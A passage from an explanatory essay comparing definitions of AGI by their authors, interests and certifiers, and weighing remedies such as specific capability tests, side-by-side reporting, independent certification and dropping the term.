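| Definition | Who wrote it | Interests in the result | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Financial and contractual, in both an early and a late verdict | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind's grid | Google DeepMind researchers and co-authors | Wider use of the grid, and the grades of the systems it covers | Nobody beyond its designers' own assessments |
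| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | A large group from many institutions, including some AI companies | Organisational, professional and intellectual | The group itself |
| High-level machine intelligence | Academics who run surveys | Professional and intellectual | Nobody, because the surveys only make forecasts |

The charter received a "partial" grade on all five questions. The ten abilities did better, with three "high" grades and two "partial", and so did Chollet's definition. Google DeepMind's grid received "high" grades for breadth and for its clear treatment of autonomy. So the charter, which best fits the critics' argument, is also one of the less precise definitions, but the grid shows that a company's researchers can write a fairly good one.

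Aguilera Briones gave all these grades himself. Nobody has yet tested whether other people would reach the same results, and some grades are open to dispute. The charter, for instance, requires "highly autonomous" systems, but he graded it only "partial" on autonomy because OpenAI provides no condition that an examiner could check. A less strict examiner might grade it "high". He admits these limits and adds that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted the framework.

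The grades also depend on his purpose, which is to let independent examiners reach a public verdict. He recognises that other purposes call for other standards. A definition that triggers safety precautions should probably give some false alarms, because waiting for certainty could be dangerous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related point using the idea of inductive risk, which is that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on the harm a mistake would cause. For example, a forecaster might accept a definition that is too rough to use in court.

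The framework is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a ranking. Its main strength is that it separates a definition's quality from its author's interests. Aguilera Briones says that an author's financial interest does not make a definition false. But such an interest gives other people a reason to want an independent check, as they would if a drug company wrote the standard for high blood pressure.

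### Remedies

Critics have proposed several ways to reduce companies' control over the definitions. The most practical is to replace AGI with more specific goals. A health service could ask whether a system spots tumours as reliably as its own radiologists, and a government could ask whether a system can break into a power station's computers, without either having to decide whether the system is generally intelligent. Specific goals also make it harder for a company to redefine success after it sees the results.

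But companies can control specific tests too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies name dangerous capabilities instead of relying on AGI, but Aguilera Briones found that each company had written its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic publishes its changes and says it hopes to have independent external reviews, while OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions with advice from an internal group. Although the goal of ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, is far more specific than most, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues worry that the publicity around it encourages researchers to chase high scores.

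A second possibility is to report a model's results under several definitions side by side. For example, a report could give the model's grade on Google DeepMind's grid, its results on the ten abilities and its success rate on paid work. Readers could then see how much the verdict depends on the choice of definition. This would take little effort, and it would have made the announcement of the "AGI era" much more informative. A company could still advertise only the result it liked best, unless it had named its definitions before testing the model.

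Publishing several results also doesn't help when somebody needs a single answer, such as whether a contract requires a payment or a law requires a company to have a licence. An outside certifier can help in such cases if it has a clear test. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 had no clear test and could not begin an examination itself. A public certifier would need the power to begin examinations and to see how a company had tested its system.

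Someone must also choose the certifier. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that use definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.12 per cent of world investment in AI but produce about 6.6 per cent of world economic output. They could not easily develop a full set of their own tests, but he thinks they could train people to examine foreign definitions, dispute them where they don't meet local needs and refuse particular changes, which would cost much less than building large AI models. He would apply the same scrutiny to a national definition, since a ministry or a local company can also choose one to suit itself.

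Inviting more people to comment would not necessarily give them much influence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, where developed countries supplied 89 per cent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Publishing the methods did not solve the problem, because people needed specialist knowledge to understand how a choice affected them or to suggest an alternative. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people discusses a question at length. Such assemblies seem more suitable for deciding which abilities matter than for designing the tests, which would still need experts.

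The most drastic remedy is to stop using the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered this in 2024 but did not insist on it, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful". Dropping the term would remove one source of confusion, but companies already have replacements. Anthropic's chief executive prefers "powerful AI", and Meta's chief executive has promised "personal superintelligence". People would still have to ask which abilities each term covers and whom those abilities benefit.

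Dropping the term might even suit OpenAI, since nobody could then say when its promise to help a careful rival applied.
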